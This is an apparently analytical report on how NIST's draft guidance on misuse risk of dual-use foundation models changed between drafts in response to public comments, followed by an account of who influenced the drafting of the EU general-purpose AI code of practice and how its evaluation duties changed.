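Between July 2024 and January 2025, NIST revised its guidance on testing whether an AI model could help people cause serious harm. It gave evaluators more advice on how to run and document a test, and it put more weight on marginal risk, the extra risk that comes from the model itself. It also dropped a recommendation that developers decide in advance how much risk is unacceptable. One new sentence repeats a list from a comment by Stanford researchers almost word for word. Several other changes match requests from many commenters, so they can't be attributed to any single commenter.

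NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a first draft of its voluntary guidance AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024 and a second in 2025. A dual-use foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that threaten public safety, or could easily be modified to do so. Under both drafts, a developer first writes threat profiles of who might misuse the model, for what task and with what harm. The developer then tests the model on related tasks, has a red team try to get around the safeguards, and uses the results to decide how to release the model.

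NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five changes, which concern evaluation methods, particular kinds of misuse, marginal risk, open models and the supply chain. NIST says it revised the draft "to improve usability and incorporate thoughtful feedback from more than 70" experts. As in New York, this documents a link to the comments as a whole. But NIST doesn't say which changes answer comments and which it made for usability, so each change needs its own grade.

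### How to run and document a test

The first draft asked developers to keep a description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Researchers called this too vague in a letter published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. They wanted NIST to list the details that matter, "such as data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, evaluator models". NIST kept its sentence and added an example with the same five items in the same order. This shared wording is the clearest link to a single commenter in this case.

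Inference parameters are settings such as how much randomness a model uses when it answers, and evaluator models grade another model's answers. These details can change a result greatly. The Stanford letter cites a study in which changes to the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If two teams get different scores for the same model, they can now compare their prompts and settings to find out why. However, NIST introduced the list with "for example", so a developer can still leave items out. NIST also didn't adopt the researchers' request that developers share evaluation code and other materials.

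The same letter asked for advice on trying different prompts, because a poor prompt makes a model look less capable than it is. The first draft recommended testing systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task. In the second draft, NIST told evaluators to "maximize model performance" by adjusting prompts, fine-tuning the model or adding software that lets it use tools. This matches the request and makes it harder for evaluators to justify stopping at the first low score.

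NIST also added an appendix that sorts tests by their setting, their grading method, the human's role and the conclusions they can support. For example, a model that fails a task much easier than the harmful one probably can't do the harmful one either, but success on the easy task proves much less. An evaluator can therefore start with the easier test and run an uplift study only if the model passes it. The appendix partly matches two earlier requests. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) had asked for technical guidance on every practice, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, had asked for a framework for measuring misuse risk.

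### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

In the first draft, NIST told developers to consider "known misuse risks", including weapons development and automated cyberattacks, but gave little advice specific to either. The second draft has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

The chemical and biological appendix advises evaluators to consult subject experts and to distinguish between governments, organised groups and individuals. For each, they should ask which existing barriers the model would lower. A model might help a beginner but not a trained scientist, so a single score for "biology" would hide this difference. Detailed threat profiles are mainly for models that could extend what malicious actors can already do. For other models, NIST says a comparison with similar models will usually be enough.

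None of the known comments asked for these appendices. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to identify the risk areas that developers should focus on, but the first draft already listed the main ones. A more likely cause is a presidential memorandum from October 2024, which required the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use models and which NIST cites in the second draft. The change therefore gets the lowest grade, "no link".

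### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In its first draft, NIST included the idea of marginal risk without using the term. The idea was part of one estimate, in which developers were to judge how much a model would help a malicious actor "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor". In the second draft, NIST limited the whole document to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" and called this marginal risk. It also told developers to measure the risk against a baseline of the tools people already have, including existing models.

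Many commenters had asked for this. On July 30, 2024, four days after NIST released its first draft, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open models. It recommended weighing the risks and benefits that open models add beyond those of closed models and other technologies. SIIA, the AI Alliance and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted NIST to follow the NTIA, and the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked for consistency with the NTIA's report. The Stanford researchers asked NIST to say that its guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk".

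Jung (2024) made the fullest case in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank. Jung conceded that the first draft had "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis" but objected that it ignored the benefits of openness, except for a footnote that mentioned weighing them. This objection overstates the problem, because NIST had also told developers to weigh benefits against risks when they set their limits.

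The change matches a request made in the consultation. The phrase "marginal risk" doesn't show that the change came from any one letter, because many letters used it. NIST and the NTIA are also both part of the Department of Commerce, so NIST had a reason to adopt the NTIA's approach even if nobody had written in.

Open-model developers had a practical reason to want this standard. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (its trained parameters), the developer can't recall the model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. A test that counts everything the model can help with would weigh heavily against open release, even if a search engine or another model would help just as much. A marginal test counts only what the model adds to what people could already do without it.

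The result then depends on what the evaluator subtracts. In the uplift example from the first section, 60% of novices succeeded with a search engine and the model. Suppose another group uses a search engine and an older open model, and 56% of them succeed:

| What the comparison group may use | Comparison group's success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a search engine nor a model | 10% | 50 points |
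| A search engine | 40% | 20 points |
| A search engine and an older open model | 56% | 4 points |

The new model is equally capable in every row. A developer who wants a low number has a reason to choose the last baseline. The second draft supports that choice because it counts existing models among the tools people already have.

Small differences are also hard to measure. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point uplift runs from about −15 to 23 points. An evaluator would need about 2,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A smaller study will usually find no statistically significant uplift, and a developer could wrongly present this result as evidence that the model adds no risk.

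A more serious worry is that measuring marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in total risk, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer accepts an uplift of up to 5 points over existing models. Five releases that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the novices' success rate from 40% to 60%. Similarly, if two companies release equally dangerous models a week apart, the second adds almost no marginal risk.

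In a comment with the same title as NIST's draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) pointed out that open release is irreversible, though they didn't criticize marginal risk directly. They wanted developers to assess highly capable models more extensively before releasing them openly, and not to openly release any model more capable than all existing ones. A test of marginal risk would also flag a model that is far ahead of the rest. The difference between the two approaches matters most when the evaluator is unsure, because a company can withdraw only a closed model if the test turns out to be wrong.

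For a single release, marginal risk is still a sensible measure. Withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of something useful. NIST also tells developers to look beyond success rates, such as at whether a model makes an attack cheaper or more frequent, and suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers might learn after release. These steps make developers less likely to underestimate the risk of one model, but they don't add up the effects of many. Reporting a second result against a fixed baseline, such as a search engine alone, would do that, but NIST doesn't ask for one in the main text of the second draft.

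### Open models

A fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024) complained that open-source AI was "something of an inconvenient afterthought" in the first draft. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* likewise described the draft as mainly about models built by closed developers at large technology companies.

The most visible change was to the security objective, which NIST renamed from "Manage the risks of model theft" to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". The old title made little sense for a model that anyone may download. The new one matches a request from the AI Alliance, which had asked NIST to make clear that confidentiality matters only for some models. The practical change is small, because the first draft had already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse.

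NIST also changed its examples of safeguards. It replaced "ensure the level of access to the model's weights is appropriate" with "Release the model in stages", which suggests offering a model through a company's servers before making the weights available. Evaluators would then have evidence from real use before the developer releases the weights, which can't be reversed. For models with available weights, NIST added a feedback mechanism for learning about misuse, which the AI Alliance had also requested.

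Jung wanted more than this, with separate guidance documents for open and closed models. NIST kept one document for both.

### Duties along the supply chain

The first draft named other parties that help manage misuse, such as companies that build products on a model, but said "they are not the focus of this document". The second draft added a section that gives roles to eight groups, including cloud providers, model-hosting platforms, outside evaluators and the public.

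An outside evaluator can now find the parts of the guidance that apply to its work, including the records it should review. A company that adapts a model can start with the original developer's risk information and then consider the risks of its own product. But NIST mostly describes what these groups "can" do, so the section is more of a guide to their roles than a set of duties.

SIIA, the AI Alliance, the Stanford researchers and Schuett and colleagues had all asked NIST to say more about other actors, but for different reasons. The AI Alliance objected to making developers "micromanage" how others use their models, while Schuett and colleagues worried that companies further along the chain could remove safeguards. The change also favours developers a little. NIST had written that developers may share influence with a partner "in some cases", and now writes that they may share responsibility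 "in many cases".

### Changes that NIST did not list

NIST weakened several recommendations without mentioning this in its announcement. Most importantly, it dropped the first draft's recommendation that developers set a level of risk they would refuse to accept for each threat profile. NIST replaced this with advice to choose safeguards that suit a model's expected capabilities.

A threshold is useful because a developer sets it before seeing the results. If a company has said it won't release a model with an uplift above 15 points, and the measured uplift is 20, the company must change the model or explain why it broke its own rule. Without a threshold, it can decide after the test that 20 is acceptable. Developers should still record why a release was within their "risk tolerances", but they could write this after the test.

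Schuett and colleagues had criticised the use of risk thresholds to decide whether to release a model, because estimates of risk are unreliable. They wanted developers to combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do unless certain safeguards are in place. NIST removed the risk thresholds without adding capability thresholds, so the revision doesn't match their request.

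NIST also relaxed its advice on red teams. It had told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". It now treats independence as one of several factors to consider, alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives. A company could follow the new advice by using a team of its own employees, who may have less reason to look for a flaw that would delay a launch.

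The first draft said that a developer who couldn't manage a model's risks should consider whether to have the release "modified, delayed, or canceled". NIST deleted "canceled". The draft also said that it may be right not to develop a dangerous model at all, which NIST replaced with advice to delay development if necessary. Jung had quoted the passage on cancelling releases as an example of pressure on open developers, but hadn't asked NIST to delete "canceled".

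| Change in the second draft | Closest known request | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Five details to record for each evaluation | Stanford HAI | Shared wording |
| Evaluators try to get the best performance from a model | Stanford HAI wanted advice on trying different prompts | Matching request |
| Appendix on measurement methods | SIIA and the AI Alliance | Matching request |
| Appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | None known | No link |
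| Marginal risk defines the scope | SIIA, the AI Alliance, Jung and others | Matching request |
| Protection from unauthorised access only "if necessary" | AI Alliance | Matching request |
| Feedback mechanism for models with available weights | AI Alliance | Matching request |
| Roles for eight groups in the supply chain | SIIA, the AI Alliance, Schuett and colleagues and others | Matching request |
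| Risk thresholds dropped | None known | No link |
| Independence becomes one factor in choosing a red team | None known | No link |
| Cancelling a release no longer mentioned | Jung criticised the passage | Matching request, loosely |

As with the risk framework, other commenters may have asked for the changes marked "no link".

### Who can claim credit?

The AI Alliance says on its website that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", without saying which. Its letter makes six general recommendations. NIST clearly followed two of them, on marginal risk and the supply chain. It partly followed three more, by acknowledging that test methods are immature, adapting some advice to open models and referring more often to existing guidance. It did little about the sixth, a more balanced account of AI's benefits. The letter's specific suggestions on theft and feedback also have counterparts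 in the new draft.

It is therefore fair to say that the text matches many of the suggestions in the Alliance's letter, but the evidence doesn't show that NIST adopted them because of the letter, since other commenters also made the two main requests. Another of the Alliance's suggestions, rewards for people who report flaws, was already in the first draft.

The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, makes a more careful claim. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), it welcomes "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback" and gives one example, more detail on timelines across a model's life. NIST added a diagram that places its seven objectives at different stages of development. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in its comment on the first draft, had also asked NIST to organise the objectives this way. NIST kept the objectives in their old order, so it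 followed both groups' suggestions only to a limited extent.

A third claim comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, which says NIST incorporated "several of the themes we emphasized" and singles out the advice for other actors in the supply chain. The AI Alliance had asked for the same advice, and the Center for AI Policy also praised it. The draft therefore moved in a direction that all three organisations favoured.

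Some commenters could also have made the same requests to the drafters through the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organisations. CDT, EPIC and GovAI all belonged to it, and Schuett sat on one of its task forces.

### Requests that failed

SIIA wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it existed, because it feared that legislators would turn the recommendations into law before anyone knew how to follow them. NIST instead removed the word from its definition of an objective, changing "aspirational outcome" to "target outcome". But it added a footnote saying that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, which gives SIIA part of what it wanted.

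Schuett and colleagues asked for the most demanding additions. They wanted developers of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, developers must explain why their test results are good enough, as well as list the tests they ran. The threshold was meant to limit the work for smaller developers. Schuett and colleagues also wanted reports of "near misses", in which a system could have caused harm but didn't, and advice on monitoring AI agents. None of these appears in the second draft's main recommendations, but NIST did adopt some of their smaller suggestions, such as a reference to physical security.

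In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), EPIC asked NIST to cover bias and discrimination. It argued that they are partly misuse risks, because an attacker could plant a bias in a model that financial companies use. EPIC also asked for privacy recommendations under all seven objectives, including red-team tests for leaks of personal data. NIST made neither change. The first draft had named bias, discrimination and hallucination as important risks outside its scope, but NIST removed those words from the passage.

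There is a case for keeping the scope narrow, because testing for help with weapons requires different experts from testing for discrimination, and NIST already covers bias in its risk framework. These are weaker reasons to exclude EPIC's example of planted bias, which is deliberate misuse by any ordinary definition.

Other groups wanted guidance on unintended harm. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted the need for future work on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. NIST still excluded accidental harm from the second draft. In the next round of comments, the Center for AI Policy asked for a separate document on accidental harm.

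### After the second round

The second comment period closed on March 15, 2025. CDT asked NIST to encourage developers to include independent experts in their red teams, which would restore some of the first draft's content. It also asked for documentation suited to its intended users and monitoring methods that protect users' privacy. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before measuring risk, which was also an idea from the first draft.

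NIST released the second draft on January 15, five days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that required the guidance. NIST had also cited a statute as a basis for the work, so the revocation didn't necessarily end it.

There is no clear evidence that NIST had published a final version as of late 2026. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, an article for the audit firm BABL AI, Werner described the guidance as still active as of August 2025 and mentioned no draft after the second. NIST's AI centre has since published separate drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies, two of the methods in the AI 800-1 appendix. Until NIST publishes another version of AI 800-1, readers cannot check whether it includes the changes requested in the second round.

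## Who had access to the drafters of the EU code?

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took written comments from hundreds of participants. They also held a series of workshops for the companies that develop the models, and one for civil society near the end. Some of those companies reportedly saw the final text before publication, when other participants could no longer comment on it. Developers also had bargaining power that nobody else had, because a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it.

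### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the process but left the writing to 13 outside experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it.

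The first plenary met online on September 30, 2024. The Commission usually puts the number of participants at about 1,000, but has also counted nearly 1,400 in the first round. Participants included developers, companies that build on their models, trade associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. After each draft, the working groups met online, participants sent written feedback through a survey, and the chairs revised the text.

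| Stage | Published | Feedback due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | July 30, 2024 | September 2024 | About 430 |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | November 28 | 354 |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | March 30 | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |

The figure of 354 comes from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The counts for the later drafts come from the Commission's reply to a researcher's December 2025 request for access to the documents. A participant could fill in both the general form and the one on risk assessment, so adding the two counts would include some people twice. Each form drew about 30% fewer responses for the third draft than for the second. Participants may have run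 out of time or stopped expecting to change anything.

These counts don't separate companies from universities or campaign groups, so they don't provide a breakdown like the one for NIST's risk framework. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the submissions as a set. It first proposed limiting the researcher's request to 15 documents and later sent several batches of files.

A few participants published their own comments. ACT (2024), the trade group also known as the App Association, posted its completed survey on the first draft. The organisers said in the survey's introduction that the final code "should reflect the different submissions as far as possible". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) announced critical comments on the third draft.

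Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks (over Christmas) on the second and 19 days on the third. By comparison, NIST allowed 60 days for comments on its benchmark draft. Many of the civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process.

### What the campaign groups found

At the end of April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. They interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Microsoft and Google had sent to EU governments. None of the participants quoted was a chair or worked for a developer, and the Commission did not answer the groups' questions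 before publication.

The investigation's main finding concerns workshops for model providers, to which the other 350 or so organisations had no access. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. European developers such as Mistral AI were also on the list. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with everyone in the plenary, but sources told the campaigners that it never did. Some minutes do exist, since the Commission's files contain records of five workshops.

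Everyone else had to rely mainly on written comments and the working group meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand through the app Slido, others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. According to the investigation, people in the meeting could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The Commission says participants could give "verbal feedback". Both accounts may be true, because some people got speaking slots, though they had to apply in advance, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion.

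Voting favours questions that many people share. A question about the comparison group in an uplift study could matter a great deal to the code, but it might interest only a few people in a large meeting and so miss the top ten.

Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, used identical wording in their papers to ask that one type of risk become optional, a change that appeared in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the shared wording as proof that the two companies coordinated. They probably did, although both could have copied the wording from a trade association.

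Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 recalled that the organisers "told us there would only be minor changes possible". Providers had their first workshop on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and a fourth round was scheduled for late March. Developers could therefore raise objections while the structure of the code could still change.

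The investigation gives stronger evidence that companies had access to the drafters than that they influenced the Code. The Commission's own pages confirm that developers had separate workshops. But the claim that the companies "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code" rests mostly on matches between their requests and the Code.

### Were developers outnumbered?

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were indeed outnumbered. If 15 companies were nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops, a little over 30 of the nearly 400 approved organisations were developers, or fewer than one in ten. But participants did not vote on the text. The chairs decided what went into it, so the other stakeholders' large majority in the plenary gave them less influence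 than it would have in a parliament.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' criticism. A spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* for Euronews. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which says developers had provider workshops in addition to their place in the plenary because they are the code's "main addressees".

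In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs emphasised written feedback, promised to use it to improve the final version, and pointed readers to a website with an explainer and answers to common questions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), released with the draft, announced plans for the extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on others' models.

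Developers have to run the tests and know things about them that outsiders don't, which is a good argument for consulting them separately. Suppose a draft required an uplift study with 500 participants before every release. A developer might know that recruiting and training the participants would take six months, by which time a newer model would have replaced the one in the study. A rights group would probably not know this, and a rule written without that information could fail in practice. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all.

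However, the developer in this example also has a reason to exaggerate. An independent laboratory that runs such studies might say that six weeks is enough, but it can't correct the developer's claim if it could not attend the workshop and never received the minutes. Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). This one example doesn't prove that developers' warnings about the code were false, but it is a reason to let someone else check them.

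Confidentiality is a weaker reason for closing the workshops. Companies may speak more freely about security or unreleased models when campaigners and journalists are absent, but they are unlikely to share trade secrets in front of about 30 competitors. The chairs could have discussed confidential matters with one company at a time and opened the workshops to independent evaluators.

### Who saw the final text first?

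Written feedback on the third draft closed on March 30, 2025. The Commission missed a May 2 deadline for the final code after extending consultations at the request of several stakeholders, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and published the code in July. An AI Office official described US companies as "very proactive" during this period. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

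There was no fourth public draft, so most participants could not comment on the changes made in those months. In an opinion article on June 30, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works on EU AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit.

Five members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint after publication. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they objected to the late removal of provisions on public transparency and to weaker measures on risk. They asked how the Commission could be protecting due process if it had not consulted Parliament on these changes, while most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

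The two accounts differ on whether a few US companies or most providers saw the text, and neither includes a document that would settle the matter. If either is right, the companies that saw it had an advantage that earlier access could not give them, because they could object to exact sentences just before the drafters finished, and no later round let others reply.

Members of Parliament had some influence on the code. Brando Benifei, one of the five, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. Industry didn't get everything it wanted either, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still called the code overly prescriptive.

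### The complaint about the consultants

*EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in July 2024 that consultants would manage the drafting. The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Reviewing or summarising comments matters most for the code's content, because if the chairs relied on a summary of the 354 submissions on the first draft, whoever wrote it could decide which objections stood out.

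All three contractors had ties to developers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The think tank's corporate members included Google, Microsoft and Meta. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. The investigation contains no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment.

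In June 2025, the campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups claimed the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* explains that the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera and relied on the Commission's tender, which barred bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work.

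The groups had a precedent from 2020, when a previous Ombudsman examined a Commission contract with the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that the Ombudsman found the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest.

The European Ombudsman appears not to have published a decision on the consultants as of late 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* doesn't mention the case among its inquiries into integrity. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries under way in 2026, and none concerns the consultants. The Ombudsman may have declined to open an inquiry or closed the case without publicity, so the lack of a published decision doesn't clear the Commission or count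 against it.

One of those three inquiries concerned the code, but on a different question. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code seemed to exempt developers from some of the AI Act's requirements on energy data. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The inquiry ended in October 2026, when the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). If the Commission's reading of its powers is correct, anyone who wanted to change a single provision had to reach the drafters before they finished.

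### The power to refuse

A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that its methods satisfy the AI Act, so the value of refusing depends on how much that alternative costs. Suppose a company expects to spend €8 million a year on following the code and €10 million on the alternative, so it will sign. If the drafters add an external evaluation that costs €3 million, following the code will cost €11 million, and the company will be better off refusing. Drafters who want its signature can therefore add no more than €2 million in new duties, however good the arguments for the evaluation are.

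Companies used this power openly. Meta's chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters would want to concede enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by its signatures, which gave developers a way to weaken the code.

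The threat not to sign works best for a company that might still sign. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. Once drafters believe such an announcement, they have little reason to make concessions to that company. Google left its decision open until July, when it committed to signing, as did Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Concessions may have persuaded Google, or it may always have intended to sign, and its signature is equally consistent with both.

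The Commission can weaken the threat by making refusal more expensive. In the example above, if closer scrutiny of companies that don't sign raised the cost of refusing to €14 million, the drafters could add up to €6 million in new duties. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could also give the code general validity without the companies' signatures, which would make the code's measures the official way to assess compliance. They add that American courts might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence, but drafters could not count on that prediction in 2025.

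Civil society groups could also walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did. Their departure could make the process look less legitimate, but it would not leave the code without companies to follow it. Some groups stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, though one representative worried that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result.

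## Which evaluation duties changed between drafts of the EU code?

The EU code's drafters took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, as Google and Microsoft had asked. They kept a duty to use outside evaluators, which industry groups wanted to make optional. They also dropped numerical targets for the quality of tests and reduced what developers have to publish.

There is better evidence of why the chairs and vice-chairs changed the EU code than of why NIST changed any of its documents. Under most commitments in the second and third drafts, they added a box explaining what they had changed, often with the objection they were answering. A box can establish a documented link between a change and a group such as "providers", though it rarely identifies anyone more precisely. The final text has no such boxes, so changes from the last four months of drafting are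 harder to trace. In March 2025, the European Commission said only in general terms that the third draft's improvements "are based on the feedback".

### Four duties in four versions

The duties in this table apply only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

| Duty | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
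| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four; discrimination becomes a risk to consider | The same four |
| External evaluation before release | Expected, with little detail | Only if the developer can't show that its model adds no risk to those already on sale, or lacks the expertise to test it | For every identified risk, unless the model is "safely derived" or "similarly safe" | Required, unless the model is "similarly safe" or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
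| Rigour of evaluations | "Scientific rigour", without a clear definition | Definitions and numerical targets | No numerical targets; detailed criteria for time, access and staff | High rigour, strong efforts to draw out a model's abilities, adequate access and resources |
| Reporting | Report to the AI Office and the public | Full report to the AI Office by release; public version with redactions | Full report to the AI Office by release; publication only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full report to the AI Office around release; public summaries where needed for the same purpose |

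The full texts of the drafts are Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final chapter on safety and security is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The four remaining risks are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The number fell from six to five partly because the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of control, which the second draft called "loss of human oversight".

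The final code removed the third draft's separate tier of "other" risks. Signatories must now consider other possible risks, such as harm to mental health, and decide whether each is systemic. They must assess the four specified risks whatever they decide about the rest. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) compares the four versions of the code for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Its claim that the final text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks is only partly right, because the four specified risks are still treated differently.

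### Why did discrimination leave the mandatory list?

The second draft covered "large-scale, illegal discrimination" that results from a model's own tendencies, but not from deliberate misuse. It gave two examples: a model that many organisations use for high-stakes automated decisions, and a model that passes an illegal pattern on to many applications built on it.

CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, asked for a broader description of discrimination risk in its comments on the first draft. It argued that the term "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also thought "illegal" was too narrow, because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to AI. The drafters kept both limits.

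Google and Microsoft wanted less testing, and they asked EU governments, in identical wording, to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional. The third draft lists "risk to non-discrimination" only among the risks for "potential consideration". A company has to assess this risk if it is reasonably foreseeable to the company and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that the developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

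Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies "got their way". The outcome did match what they requested, but the evidence doesn't show that their requests caused it. Google's and Microsoft's papers share identical wording, but the campaigners don't show that any of it reappeared in the draft.

The drafters gave a different reason in the third draft. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said that some of the risks they had considered were serious, but that other laws or other parts of the AI Act would deal with them better. One example they gave was the Act's chapters on AI systems, which put duties on those who build and use applications. In the same box, the drafters credited stakeholders with a much smaller change, the return of the name "loss of control", but they did not credit feedback for the change on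 discrimination.

Some of the evidence supports their explanation. A weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, whereas help with designing a weapon tends to become more dangerous as models improve. The second draft's criteria for choosing risks already included whether a risk was linked to high-impact capabilities and whether a developer could assess it at the level of the model. In the same draft, the AI Office warned that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. These doubts were therefore published before anyone could comment on the second draft, although companies may have raised them in the first round.

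Other evidence counts against it. One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blames the change on a narrow reading of the law that only counts risks resulting from a model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters also applied their reasoning unevenly. They kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, even though it depends heavily on how a company deploys a model and the Act already bans some manipulative techniques in AI systems.

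*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, made the same argument for removing manipulation as well. The final text still includes manipulation. The drafters evidently did not remove every risk that companies objected to, nor every risk that another law covers.

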